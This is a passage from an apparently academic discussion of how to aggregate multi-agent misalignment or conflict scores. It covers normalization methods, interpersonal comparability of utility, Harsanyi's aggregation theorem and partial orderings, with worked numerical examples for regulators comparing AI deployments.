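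With three agents, rescaling one agent's weights can change which option looks better. Suppose the retailer in the shopping example can lower a conflict value on household goods by 0.2, either between the customer and the recommender or between the customer and itself. The first option looks better because it removes 0.155 of weighted conflict, while the second removes 0.130. But if the recommender's weight of 1.0 represents only as much concern as 0.25 on the others' scale, the first option removes just 0.077. The second option is better whenever the recommender's 1.0 represents less concern than the retailer's 0.7. Reducing the recommender's weights on both issues to a quarter of their stated values also lowers the overall score from 0.26 to 0.16.

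There is little evidence for a common scale in either of the published case studies. In the driving example, the car's weights are based on competition penalties and the pedestrian's on estimates of human concern, and nothing connects these two sources.

### Testing the usual normalizations

Range normalization rescales each agent's weights so that its least important issue gets 0 and its most important gets 1. This would give the car a weight of 0 on stop signs and the pedestrian a weight of 0 on speed. The geometric mean would then count any conflict on those two issues as 0.

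Dividing each agent's weights by its largest one avoids creating zeros, but the result depends on which issues are listed. If the analyst drops pedestrian collisions, the pedestrian's weight on vehicle collisions rises from 0.15 to 1. Both methods also assume that every agent's greatest concern matters equally, even if one agent is most concerned about a checkout total and another about loss of life.

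A similar problem arises when analysts rescale the costs of situations instead of the weights of issues. In an example from Hall and colleagues, outcome x costs two agents 2 and 4, outcome y costs them 4 and 2, and outcome z costs each of them 3. Dividing each agent's costs by their range, which is 2, gives x and y the same total. If z instead costs the agents 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, and the totals are 1.33 for x and 1.67 for y. Changing only z's costs breaks the tie between x and y, which violates independence.

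The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Daniel Hausman with a moral objection to giving everyone's best outcome the same score and everyone's worst outcome the same score. One person may be content with cheap food while another is satisfied only by caviar. Treating their satisfaction as equal could be unfair to the person with modest tastes. The objection is more pressing for AI systems because a developer can choose what satisfies the system.

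Standardization subtracts the mean from each figure and divides by the standard deviation. It makes some weights negative, so the geometric mean may not exist. The mean and standard deviation also change with each new observation, as Welsch notes, which makes comparisons over time unreliable. Fixed reference values, such as legal limits, avoid that instability, but the choice of values is partly arbitrary. Giving every agent the same total weight ignores differences in how much they have at stake.

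Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, propose treating the smallest difference each person can notice as one unit, equal for everyone. This unit can be measured in humans, but it could produce absurd results for software. If a person can distinguish 20 levels of concern and a program stores its weights to three decimal places, the program has about 50 times as many units, and its developer could add more by storing another digit.

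Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside the agents. In the simplest case the unit is money, and an extra dollar raises everyone's utility by one, however much they already have. More generally, they allow any objective change to the world whose amounts can be added together. Utilities are comparable if the same change raises all of them by the same amount. They prove that a planner who relies only on such comparisons, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's axioms, must add the utilities.

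There may be no common unit, or there may be several. Caradonna and Raines show that different units can lead to different rankings, and that even the sum and the product of people's utilities can correspond to different choices of unit. In the case of misalignment, suppose deployment A wastes one hour for a customer whose time is worth $50 an hour, and deployment B wastes two hours for a customer whose time is worth $10 an hour. A is better if the waste is measured in hours, but B is better if it is measured in dollars. Choosing between these units is an ethical decision, because counting in dollars gives more weight to people who earn more.

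None of these methods works well for every mixture of humans and AI systems. A common external unit has the clearest meaning where one exists, so it seems the best choice for losses of time or money. For other issues, an outside estimate of the stakes is probably easier to defend than any way of normalizing the weights that agents report themselves.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Regulators often have to compare deployments whose effects are uncertain. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 gives an argument for sums in such cases. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay, applies it to an AI that acts on the preferences of a whole population. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay's version has three assumptions:

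- Each person, and the AI, chooses among gambles by maximizing the expected value of some utility function.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI.
- There is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way, with a strict preference.

The AI must then maximize the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities. For misalignment, we can replace each person's utility with the conflict each agent faces, and the AI's preferences with the overall score. This requires a fixed population, shared probabilities, and agents who judge uncertain situations by their expected conflict.

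The argument for the theorem has three steps. First, unanimity implies that two gambles with the same expected conflict for every agent must have the same expected score, so the expected score depends only on the list of the agents' expected conflicts. Second, tossing a coin to choose between two gambles averages both their lists and their scores. Third, only a weighted sum of the expected conflicts, possibly with a constant added, always gives the averaged list the average of the two scores.

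Other rules, such as taking the maximum, can favor a deployment that is worse in expectation for every agent. Suppose deployment A puts one of two agents, chosen by a coin toss, in total conflict and leaves the other with none. Deployment B gives both agents a conflict of 0.6 for certain. Each agent's expected conflict is 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B. But the highest conflict under A is always 1, so a regulator who minimizes the expected maximum chooses B.

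The pairwise-conflict score passes this test if each agent's conflict is defined as its average weighted conflict with the others, because the overall score is the average of those figures. But the theorem does not determine the weights in the sum, so it does not solve the problem of comparing agents.

A regulator who adjusts agents' weights issue by issue to reflect their stakes risks choosing an option that every agent values less. In an example from the comments on the essay, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Suppose a planner counts Bob's values double for prostate cancer and Alice's double for breast cancer, because each is more likely to get that disease. The totals are 210 for prostate cancer and 180 for breast cancer, so the planner chooses the prostate cancer cure, although both people value the other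 more. The adjustment could still be right if the agents' own figures omit part of what they stand to lose.

The main objection to sums is that they ignore distribution. A conflict of 1 for one agent and 0 for another has the same total as 0.5 for each. The essay argues that equality is valuable because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already include this aversion. It also argues that adding a further term for equality could lead the AI to choose something everyone opposes.

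This reply does not fully answer the objection. A person's attitude to gambling with their own interests need not determine how a regulator should treat conflicts between people. Critics such as John Weymark and John Roemer have also questioned whether utilities that describe choices among gambles measure well-being in a way that can suitably be added up. Caradonna and Raines offer a partial defense. They find that, for sufficiently varied preferences, only these utilities, their normalized logarithms and simple combinations of the two share a common unit.

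An analyst could square each agent's conflict before adding. If one agent has a conflict of 1 and the other 0, the score is then 1, while 0.5 for each scores 0.5. This is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem only if agents also judge their own risks by expected squared conflict. Otherwise, in the coin-toss example, the squared total is 1 under A and 0.72 under B, so the regulator again chooses B, under which both agents expect more conflict.

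Fairness can also conflict with the assumption that the overall ranking follows expected value. In another example from the comments, one agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips and the other with staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. To leave neither agent worse off than a fight would, an AI has to prefer a fair coin toss to choosing either outcome for certain. An AI that maximizes expected value cannot have that preference, because the expected value of the toss is halfway between the values of the two outcomes, so it cannot exceed both.

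One suggestion in the discussion is to toss the coin first and then build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. The critic replied that such an AI would not represent the pair's joint preferences, since the agents had already found a fair compromise themselves. If a regulator using a misalignment score cares about giving each side a fair chance, the rule for choosing between deployments has to include that concern separately, because an expected sum cannot capture it.

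### Rankings on which all admissible scales agree

Analysts rarely know the exact rate of exchange between two scales, but they usually know something about it. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, therefore studied cases between full comparability and none. He also asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. The answer is no on almost any reasonable scale, so this question doesn't require a precise one.

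The method is to list every scale that seems admissible and rank one situation above another only if the first ranks higher on every one. Suppose the regulator comparing deployments X and Y adds a third, Z, and thinks $100 is worth between half an hour and two hours.

| Deployment | Hours | Hundreds of dollars | Total if $100 = 0.5 hours | Total if $100 = 1 hour | Total if $100 = 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
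| X | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 10 | 19 |

X beats Z at every rate in this range, although Z wastes less time. Y could be better or worse than either, so the regulator leaves those two comparisons open. This gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and not others. Better information can complete it. If the regulator can narrow the rate to between 0.9 and 1.4 hours, X is best, Y second and Z last throughout that range.

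A regulator who wants to keep a numerical score could publish a range instead of a single number. The ranges are 5 to 14 for X, 7 to 13 for Y and 5.5 to 19 for Z. They are useful for checking a legal maximum, since a deployment clearly complies if the top of its range is below the limit. But they are a poor basis for comparing deployments. The ranges for X and Z overlap even though X is better at every rate, because the same uncertain rate affects both totals. A report should therefore also state which pairs have the same order at every rate.

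In the shopping example, suppose the recommender's weights are worth between 25% and 100% of their stated values. The pairwise-conflict score is then between 0.16 and 0.26. That whole range is below a legal maximum of 0.3, but determining whether the score exceeds a maximum of 0.2 would require a better estimate.

When the scales disagree, Welsch suggests computing many indices and reporting the share that show an improvement as a rough likelihood that the situation has improved. That share depends on which indices the analyst includes. For example, X beats Y whenever $100 is worth less than 1.5 hours. If the regulator tries evenly spaced values from 0.5 to 2 hours per $100, X wins in about 67% of cases. If the regulator instead expresses the same range as $50 to $200 per hour and spaces those values evenly, X wins in about 89%. X beats Z under either spacing.
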